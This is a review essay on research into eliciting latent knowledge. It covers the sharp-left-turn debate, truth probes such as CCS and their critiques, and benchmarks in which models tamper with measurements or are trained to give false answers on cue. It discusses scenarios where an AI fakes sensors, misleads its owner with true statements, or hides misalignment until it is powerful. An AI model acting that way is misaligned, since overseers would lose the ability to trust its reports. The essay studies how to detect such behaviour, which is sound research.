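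The second comment seems closer to ARC's rules. The worst-case standard covers any coherent story of failure, including one with a sudden jump in capability, so ARC could not dismiss the sharp left turn as outside its scope. It could only ask whether Soares had told a coherent story, and Christiano's reply was mostly about that.

### Other places capabilities could come from

Christiano agreed that an AI might gain abilities by means other than gradient descent, and said he often thought about such cases. He listed four and explained why he did not consider any of them fatal.

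| Where the new ability comes from | Why it is a problem | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model searches internally for good hypotheses or policies | The developers don't run this search, so they can't align it directly | Train the model to align its own search, and make that about as easy to learn as an unaligned search |
| Patterns of thought compete inside the model, and the ones that gain influence take over | Nobody chose them, and the model has little control over the competition | Use the same approach, or run a deliberate search that is powerful enough to do better |
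| The model chooses how to think by predicting what works | A new way of thinking may lead it away from its goals | A model that is aligned so far will try to choose ways of thinking that keep it aligned |
| The model puts new algorithms to use | They may have alignment problems of their own | An aligned model will want to solve those problems too, and researchers can study likely algorithms in advance |

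He found the second case the trickiest. A large enough network might be badly misaligned before training began, just because some patterns of activity came to dominate others during a single run. He still thought it made sense to start with gradient descent, because it was among the hardest search methods to align and the one most likely to cause trouble in practice.

Christiano also interpreted the comparison with human culture differently. He argued that if people had cared about how much human DNA there is in the universe, they would have shaped their culture to produce more of it, insofar as they shaped it on purpose. In his view, people drifted away from what selection favoured because they had never held that goal, not merely because knowledge accumulated outside the genes.

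If that is right, an AI that is well aligned before the turn has a good chance of staying aligned through it. But Soares did not expect the AI to be well aligned beforehand. He expected it to have misalignments that it had not noticed and that made no difference while it was weak, but would matter once it became powerful. Christiano's last two answers work only if developers have already removed these misalignments. To do that, they would need to have solved most of the problem for ordinary training, which is what ARC was trying to do.

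Christiano thought Soares's objection about unreadable concepts added little. ARC wanted to update the reporter together with the model, so it usually considered a single step of gradient descent and asked how to turn a good reporter before the step into a good reporter after it. Christiano thought Soares was either repeating that some knowledge arrives outside gradient descent or saying only that ARC might fail to solve ELK. He also rejected the picture of the reporter as a second AI that studies an alien mind from outside. He asked for a specific example of a computation that the AI might be performing and an ARC-style reporter could not follow.

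Christiano anticipated the objection that nobody can supply such an example because the dangerous kinds of thinking are the ones people don't understand. He argued that researchers can take a reasoning trick that people discovered only by luck and ask whether an alignment method would have worked if they had never discovered it. They can also invent facts about mathematics or physics for an AI to exploit. And many of ARC's proposals, such as a penalty on computing time, did not depend on people understanding the AI's reasoning, so there was no obvious reason for them to fail once people stopped understanding it.

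### Does the hard part have to be concrete?

A disagreement about how to do research underlay this exchange. Christiano recommended working on the hardest difficulty one can describe concretely, and not becoming too pessimistic about an approach until one can see fairly concretely where it is stuck. He thought Soares was relying on a rough intuition that neither experiments nor formal reasoning had tested. Christiano believed he understood MIRI's position better than almost anyone outside MIRI, but he still could not say why the sharp left turn should defeat ELK.

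John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is not at MIRI, objected that this advice assumes that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem "is not itself the hard part". If it is the hard part, researchers who work only on problems they can already state will keep solving the wrong ones. Wentworth thought researchers could often notice the same obstacle in many plans long before they could define it. He compared ignoring that evidence to saying that nobody has any idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial is over. He also worried that ARC's method would lead to plans that overlook dangers nobody has thought of.

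Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant examples of the difficulty and of particular approaches that it defeats, not something formal. He would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously if researchers had tried many plausible plans and watched them fail for a common reason that was hard to articulate. But he thought existing plans failed for reasons that were easy to describe, such as ontology mismatch. He compared himself to a cryptographer fixing a known way for attackers to intercept messages while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He agreed that security is hard, but saw that as no reason to leave the known attack unfixed.

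Another commenter pointed out that Wentworth's approach is also risky, because researchers could spend years trying to define a difficulty that does not exist. Wentworth thought this unlikely, because they would first have to see the same pattern in several plans, and if they had imagined it, they would have plenty of chances to notice while trying to make it precise.

ARC's later work gives each of them some support. ARC has spent years trying to define an explanation, so stating the problem has been a large part of the difficulty. But ARC came to that question as Christiano recommended, by working through concrete reporters and finding out why each one failed. Neither point shows that a sharp left turn will happen, because the alignment problem could be hard to state even if capabilities never suddenly outpace alignment.

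### How much does the evolution example show?

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two alignment researchers who appear in an imaginary dialogue in the post, replied that Soares was too confident. Shah agreed that his own preferred plans would not help much in a sharp left turn, and said this was because he did not expect one. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20%. For both of them, a plan that would fail after a sharp left turn could still be well worth pursuing.

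Much of the case for the turn comes from human evolution, which some commenters thought was the wrong comparison. Quintin Pope argued that evolution never trained anyone's values directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuits, and each person's values then came from those circuits and their own experiences. He thought AI training is more like learning within one lifetime, where reward and values seem much more closely linked. For example, somebody who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to create a world without dogs. Human lifetimes also provide billions of examples to learn from, while the evolution of the human species provides only one.

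The comparison with people is less reassuring than it seems, because people also behave unexpectedly when their circumstances change. One commenter gave the example of a man who grows up somewhere hostile to his sexuality, hides it, and waits until he has enough power to leave. His environment "trained" him to conform, but he did so only on the surface. Soares fears that an AI would do the same, though its trainers might know more about its internal state than the man's neighbours knew about his.

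A commenter also objected to Soares's claim that new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Human culture outpaced human genes partly because parents cannot use DNA to pass on what they learn, so nearly all knowledge has to be passed on some other way. The commenter saw no clear equivalent in how developers train language models. If gradient descent can put new knowledge directly into a model's parameters, there is less reason to expect most of the model's abilities to come from elsewhere.

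A commenter on Soares's post also doubted the brain-scanning story, observing that neuroscientists who want to understand people spend much of their time on other animals, which suggests that what they learn carries over. Another replied that they do so mostly for ethical reasons. On his reading of Soares, a complete understanding of a chimpanzee's brain might be useful for understanding a person's, but people would have very little time to learn the rest before somebody built a dangerous system. This reading makes the argument more plausible, but also makes it a claim about deadlines. A reporter that fell behind the AI could in principle catch up, if developers were willing and able to stop and wait for it.

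### Wentworth and the concepts an AI might share with people

Wentworth had a different view of what matters most for ELK. He suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds end up with many of the same ones, which he calls natural abstractions. Roughly, a natural abstraction is a summary that keeps the information about a thing that matters at a distance and drops the rest. Someone who wants to know whether a diamond will still be on its pedestal tomorrow does not need the exact position of every atom. A mind that ignored the summary would have to compute more and would gain nothing.

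If Wentworth is right, extreme forms of the ontology mismatch that ARC worried about should be rare. A predictor that tracks atoms would still have some internal structure that corresponds to "diamond", and researchers who understood the mathematics of such concepts could find it. A commenter similarly argued that the concept of an apple stayed useful when physicists replaced Newton's mechanics with quantum mechanics, so an AI might keep its concept of a diamond while its theory of matter changed. This would also answer Soares's worry about unreadable concepts, at least for ordinary objects.

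Soares welcomed Wentworth's idea because "if it succeeded by its own lights" it would address the hard problem. He thought Wentworth was trying to identify an AI's concepts in a way that would still work after those concepts had changed, which he considered the first step towards aiming an AI at a goal. But he did not believe the central hypothesis in the form the plan needs. He thought the plan was slightly less likely to work than interpretability was to succeed so well that people could understand and redirect one of the first AGIs, and he considered both very unlikely.

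Soares imagined Wentworth admitting that he spent most of his time on a description of human values. Wentworth replied that this was wrong, and that he was studying how abstractions come to be represented inside minds and machines. In another comment, he said he would want interpretability tools to keep working when the AI's architecture or concepts change, and to connect structures inside the AI to things people recognise by more than a loose correlation. Developers would also need some guarantee that no important reasoning bypasses the structures the tools can read. Understanding a hundred parts of a network one at a time would not be enough, because developers still would not know what the parts do together.

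One reader of Soares's post doubted that knowing an AI shares the human concept of diamonds would be enough for researchers to find that concept in its network. Two minds might store the same concept in completely different formats, and many formats may be equally natural.

Even if Wentworth's research succeeded completely, it would not rule out the human simulator, since the 2026 impossibility theorem already assumes that the AI and its developers share all the relevant concepts. "What a person would believe after seeing this footage" may be just as natural a concept as "where the diamond is". The research could help developers find both concepts inside the network, but they would still need a way to tell which one the reporter is using.

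## Can a probe tell truth from what a human would say?

No probe yet reliably tells truth from what a human would say. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text, to detect a property such as truth. Probes can often recover correct answers from these activations even when they are trained without labels showing which answers are correct. But the same kind of probe may instead detect some other property of the text, such as a character's opinion, and researchers can't tell from its training score which property it detects.

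Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They took up ARC's problem but dropped the worst-case standard and asked what they could recover from existing language models.

### Finding truth without labels

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They run both through a language model and record the activations at the last word. These activations differ because the texts end in different words and because only one of the texts is true. To remove the effect of the different endings, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

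They then train a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the text is true. If the probe gives *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for that question is

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has a loss of 0.25. One that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

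The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the method needs no labels. This makes it attractive for ELK, because the probe isn't trained to match human answers.

The loss also stays the same if the probe's answers are reversed. A probe that gives 0.01 to "Yes" and 0.99 to "No" scores just as well, although it implies that cats are not mammals. To measure accuracy, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. This takes one bit of information from the labels and means the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They also described a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and".

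### A gain of four percentage points

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering film reviews, news topics, common sense and other subjects. They compared it with zero-shot answers, where the prompt contains no worked examples and the answer is whichever option the model assigns the higher probability. They adjusted these answers so that the model chose each option half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the other five models.

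| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS's average gain is 4 percentage points across five models, but just under 2 points when T5 is excluded. CCS closes only about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot answers and a probe trained with labels.

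A second test has more to do with latent knowledge. The researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, expecting the model to continue the pattern even if it could answer correctly. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations can contain a better answer than the model gives.

It is less clear that the model was suppressing something it knew. Most of the other models were not misled at all. Burns and colleagues also found that starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had much the same effect as starting it with incorrectly answered ones, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop in accuracy. They didn't test a model that lies on purpose, because they knew of no suitable experiment.

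### Burns's case that truth has few rivals

People knew the answers to all these questions, so high accuracy doesn't show whether a probe detects truth or human belief. Collin Burns acknowledged this in December 2022, when he explained how CCS might fit into a larger plan. He guessed that models at the time represented only something like "what a human would say is true", and that much more capable models would also represent what they themselves take to be true. He argued that researchers could separate the two.

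Burns argued that representing whether a claim is true, and whether people would believe it, helps a model predict text. Working out what Bill Gates in particular would think of the claim would rarely help. Burns therefore expected a model to consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that pass the CCS consistency test. Researchers could find one, search for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until they had found them all.

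They would then need only a little extra information to choose from the list, such as one bit for two candidates. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not be very different. Researchers could get this information without labels by asking questions that are too hard for any person. The feature for human belief should then give probabilities close to 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

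In the vault example, the plan is to use such questions to learn which feature is which, then read the model's own-belief feature when the footage looks reassuring. If the camera has been hacked, the human-belief feature would still indicate that the diamond is safe, but the own-belief feature would not. This would solve the human simulator problem if the own-belief feature exists and keeps the same meaning in both kinds of question.

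Paul Christiano was sympathetic, but he thought it mattered less whether a method used labels than how simply the model stored the truth. If a model stores truth very simply, such as along a single direction in its activations, then answering honestly is much simpler than almost any way of cheating that ARC had described. Training on human labels with a penalty on complexity should then work as well. He thought it more likely than not that models would store truth this simply, at least for some time past human level.

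Another researcher objected that truth-like features could be far more numerous than Burns assumed. If a model stored each fact on its own axis, with a positive value for true and a negative value for false, every combination of kept and flipped signs would give a direction that behaves consistently when a statement is negated. Three facts would give 8 such directions, and 100 facts would give 2¹⁰⁰. The researcher didn't think real networks store facts this way, but thought they might store groups of facts, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, and that these groups could combine in the same way.

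Others replied that a model's parameters limit how many distinct features it can compute. That is a reasonable point, but it doesn't help CCS, which accepts any direction with a low loss, even one the model doesn't use.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the claim that few other features behave like truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), they first proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "cat", a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has the property, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can change any probe's answers into any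 other pattern without changing its loss.

The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that the probe can be as simple as a weighted sum. That depends on the structure of the model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

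The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, at random. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was no longer the most prominent pattern.

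The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

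In a subtler version, Alice sorted short texts by topic. The prompt showed her answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate.

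These results resemble the human simulator, since the probes seem to report what somebody in the text would say. Farquhar and colleagues noted, however, that in the film-review experiment the probe might detect only whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one at the end of the text. The probe would still have failed to find the truth, but the result wouldn't show that it had found a belief. Word-matching explains less in the company experiment, where Alice's final answer is missing, but the effect there was also weaker.

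They also rejected Burns's claim that truth-like features are few, arguing that representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. They expected better consistency tests to exclude the banana and shed features but not these, because a simulated person's beliefs are also consistent. Neither side had counted the features in a real model, so both were guessing about what helps with prediction. Farquhar and colleagues cited Fabien Roger for evidence that CCS has more than one solution, since he had built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger called the research direction promising but thought people had got "a bit carried away" with the results.

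The consistency test is also probably not what makes CCS work. PCA ignores consistency, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Burns and colleagues' own results, a version based on PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Most of this accuracy seems to come from pairing "Yes" texts with "No" texts, which makes truth stand out when nothing else differs more between the paired texts.

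### Negated sentences, and whether probes find beliefs

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30b, using simple statements labelled true or false. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were 81–83% accurate. They then negated some of the statements, for instance by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Even when training included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy rose to only 53–60%.

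CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on sentences paired with their negations. The probes had a very low loss, but their accuracy was 50–57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. At the model's last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the negation, even though CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this.

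Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that someone could probably fix this particular fault. They had a more general objection, which applies to human belief directly. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1.

The property "*x* is true and commonly believed" passes the same consistency test as "*x* is true". Adding the other laws of probability to the test would exclude some properties but not single out truth. Labels don't solve the problem either, because truth and common belief almost always agree on the statements that people can label.

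The loss also creates a problem for Burns's plan to recognise human belief by its uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a CCS probe gets a lower loss by giving 99% and 1%. CCS training therefore removes much of the difference between confident and unsure answers. Burns's plan needs that difference, so the method would have to change to preserve it.

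They also asked when a probe's output counts as the model's belief. Suppose an investor has an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. The investor can forecast perfectly by reversing them, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate information that the model never uses. So besides accuracy, one has to show that the model relies on the representation the probe reads to do its task, and that this representation can be wrong.

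This distinction could matter even to an owner who only wants to know whether the diamond is still there, because nobody can measure a probe's accuracy on thefts that people can't detect. For those thefts, evidence that the probe reads something the model relies on would be one of the few reasons to trust it.

Levinstein and Herrmann argued that experiments have to settle whether language models have beliefs. They rejected some critics' claim that a system which only predicts the next word cannot track truth, because tracking truth may be a good way to predict words.

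### Attempts at repair

Burns had called CCS a prototype and had never claimed that it could separate a model's beliefs from human ones. He expected additional unsupervised tests to do that, so the critiques cast more doubt on this plan than on the paper's accuracy figures. Researchers have since tried a few ways to reduce the influence of other features on the probe.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the subtraction step in CCS. CCS subtracts one average from all the "Yes" texts and another from all the "No" texts, which leaves any other prominent pattern in place. Cluster-norm first sorts the pairs into groups with similar activations, then subtracts each group's average. If the groups correspond to bananas and sheds, much of the difference between them should disappear. But this cannot help with a feature that resembles truth so closely that the two don't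 form separate groups.

In a talk about the DeepMind paper *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the speaker suggested looking beyond consistency. A model may store truth with a different structure from the beliefs of the people it simulates, and research on its internal mechanisms might reveal the difference. This would give researchers the extra information Burns wanted without relying on what people can check.

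### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

The most successful recent method has the model label a whole dataset itself instead of using a probe. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues use an algorithm called internal coherence maximization to search for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable, which means that the model assigns each label a high probability given the others. They then train the model on these labels.

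Wen and colleagues report that this method is competitive with training on human labels for identifying common misconceptions, checking school mathematics and judging how helpful an answer is. They also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which did better than a similar assistant trained with human supervision.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) contains the experiment closest to ELK. Language models are far better than people at guessing the gender of a blog's author, so human labels are poor, but the researchers still have the correct answers. Neither prompting with weak human labels nor a company's usual training for its commercial models brought out the model's full ability. This is some evidence that a method without labels can elicit more than what people would say. However, the human answers here were just inaccurate, whereas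 in the vault example people are confident and wrong for a reason the AI can predict.

The same paper includes a test that was meant to fail. The researchers decided, without telling the model, that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, and their algorithm did no better than chance. The algorithm can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the task, so it finds truth only where truth is salient.

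In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else is more salient. They compared CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting on Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation by training a probe on labelled comparisons of which number is larger and applying it to harder tasks.

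In one test, the methods had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The effect DeepMind found with Alice's opinion therefore also occurs in newer models, though it was smaller here.

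A test on political statements gave a worse result. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, every method except a combination of many PCA probes still gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness.

Another test covers the case where nearly all the available examples are harmless, as they would be for any vault owner. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, and scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use those examples, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

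Burns's plan also requires a feature's confidence to be informative, which a third test examined. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method would give firm scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. But every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was about equally confident on both, even when it was accurate on the mathematics. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions, and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

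Canavan and colleagues also tried something close to Burns's idea of listing the candidates. They took up to 256 PCA directions or random probes, hoping that at least some would track truth, and combined them using weights based on either agreement among the probes or accuracy on the easy labelled task. This helped with some distracting features but was not reliable. It does not directly test Burns's argument, because he wanted to identify the single right feature and they combined many. They also left out methods that retrain the model, though one of their prompting methods resembles Wen and colleagues' algorithm and takes less compute.

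Even a probe that detected truth would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. The vault's AI could mislead its owner by truthfully answering that the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal. Asking plain questions, as ARC insists on doing, gives some protection because the owner can ask whether the diamond is in the room.

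In practice, simply asking a model is still hard to beat. When Anthropic had models classify their own statements as truthful or not, the models scored 0.82 on the same kind of scale, where 0.5 is chance. Its best technique, asking a model it had fine-tuned for honesty, scored 0.88.

Researchers still cite CCS, but often for a more modest claim. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* lists it among the evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. The critiques don't refute that claim, because probes trained with labels could find the answers even when CCS picked up on the word "banana" instead. But without labels, researchers still wouldn't know which direction to read, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a wrong choice could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. To catch such errors in advance, experimenters need models whose hidden beliefs they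 already know. Cooney (2026) built such models in *Did you lie?*, and every activation-based lie detector tested did much worse on them than on models that were only prompted to lie.

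## What have tests with known hidden answers shown?

Methods for eliciting knowledge can often recover an answer that a model has learned but does not give. How well they do depends heavily on how the experimenters built the model, and no test so far covers the cases that worried ARC most.

In these tests, experimenters choose questions whose answers they know and arrange for a model to output something other than the true answer to some of them. They withhold the true answers to those questions from the method they are testing. They then compare the method's score with a baseline, such as simply asking the model, and often with a ceiling, which they get by training on the true answers.

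### The vault as a Python program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the shine and description checks so that they always pass. All three measurements therefore indicate a diamond that is no longer there.

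The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never fake all the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, the fakes, every measurement passes although the diamond is gone. The method gets the programs and the measurements, but no labels showing which untrusted programs are fakes. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real diamond above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The baselines fine-tune a language model to predict the measurements, either on the trusted programs alone or on all the programs.

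Roger and colleagues built three more datasets on the same plan.

| Dataset | Example of a fake | Trusted examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The robber takes the diamond and every check still passes | Programs with simple actions | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories | An AI forges a bank's website so that an auditor thinks it met its profit target | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
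| Text properties | A rewritten text has the expected features, but for the wrong reason | Texts without the edits that cause this | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Code | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests only add equal numbers | Functions of up to four lines | No new method beat the baselines |

One of the better methods trains a probe to recognise failed tampering. For example, if the hardness check passes and the shine check fails, somebody may have tried to fake both results and managed only one. The probe may then also recognise tampering that makes every check pass. This method performed best on the stories, and ARC later hoped to use half-finished tampering in a similar way.

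The diamond results are hard to judge because Roger and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They write in the main text that no method comes close to the ceiling, but in their summary table four nearly match it. They call the diamond dataset their least realistic. The code dataset is the only one close to a problem developers are likely to face soon, and the new methods failed on it. But the model was poor at predicting which code tests would pass, so it may have had little knowledge to elicit.

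These datasets do include an alternative to the truth that a method could report by mistake. The experimenters train the model to predict the measurements, so its activations must represent what the sensors will show, which is what a human simulator would report. On the trusted data, that always agrees with the truth. A method that correctly identifies the fakes has therefore solved the problem ARC described, of telling apart two answers that fit the trusted data equally well, at least for those fakes.

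### Alice, Bob and the 89% figure

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to give wrong answers on cue. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". Bob's rule places cities east of Greenwich, such as Sydney, in the Northern Hemisphere. In arithmetic, his rule adds one to the first digit of the correct result, so 400 + 123 = 623 counts as true.

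The most demanding test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Because Alice is right, a probe could fit the training data equally well by tracking the correct answer or the answer the model will give. The two differ only when Bob answers.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

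The scores again measure ranking, and guessing would score 0.5. The floor is 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. The 89% in the paper's abstract comes from an easier test, which used questions of every difficulty for both training and testing.

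| Probe | All questions | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers, with labels | 89% | 75% |
| Difference between averages on pairs of answers, with labels | 85% | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 66% | 54% |
| The version of CCS based on PCA | 66% | 54% |

Most of the time, these probes followed the truth rather than Bob. This result measures how often one particular set-up produces a truthful reporter, whereas the 2026 impossibility theorem gives no probabilities.

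Methods without labels did worse. Their main attraction is that they can train on questions nobody can answer, but when Mallen and colleagues added the hard questions and Bob's contexts to the training data, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and the PCA version 36%. Both methods seldom learned to copy Bob, though, whereas probes with labels sometimes did so in the model's later layers. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where the probe kept at least 95% of its best advantage over guessing, measured on the kind of question it had trained on.

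The wording of the questions mattered too. On Mistral 7B, the average share recovered fell from 63% to 41% when the questions used a mixture of phrasings instead of one. CCS fell from 67% to roughly zero, while the best probe that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded a probe's output at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell curve to these outputs, and flagged new cases that fell far from it. The best version scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, averaged over 11 datasets. The detector seems to respond to what the model is doing, not just to the change of name, because it scored lower on three datasets where the name changed but Alice's and Bob's contexts led to similar behaviour. Scores there were between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the dataset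 and the probe. The method is still far from ARC's proposal, since it contains no explanation of why the model gives its usual answers.

Mallen and colleagues themselves point out a more serious limitation. Their probes start from cases where the model answers truthfully. A model could instead always use a process that does not track the truth but gives false answers only where nobody can check. A human simulator works like this, and an experiment with Alice and Bob cannot detect it.

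### Learning from a weaker teacher

Collin Burns, who had introduced CCS, then worked at OpenAI on a test of what a strong model learns from a teacher that makes mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling for accuracy. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the ceiling the larger model closed when trained on the small model's labels. Mallen and colleagues later adapted this measure.

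The strong model closed some of the gap in nearly every case, though how much varied by task. It would have closed none of the gap if it had only copied its teacher.

| Task | Share of the gap closed by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
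| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The strong models did copy some errors. On the language questions, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted its teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues had more success adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer mistakes. But the method did little or made results worse on some datasets, especially when teacher and student were similar in size.

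Larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warned against concluding from this that more capable models are less likely to simulate their supervisors, which would be good news for ELK. Their students had never learned to imitate small language models, so copying one's odd mistakes was hard. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which makes copying a human supervisor much easier.

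A second worry was that the student models had already been trained on internet text in which people answer similar questions. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the researchers used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train a newer vision model whose earlier training had included no classification labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

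### Telling the model who is marking

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* was motivated by ELK, but its two experiments test something simpler. The method describes the evaluator to the model in each training example. In the first experiment, Harris, Corra and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on political articles with four slants, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked for "unbiased" articles, a label the model had not seen in training. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the resulting articles even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

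But the original model, with no extra training, scored 82.0%. The labels undid just under half of the damage the biased articles had caused, and they did not bring out anything the original model would have hidden.

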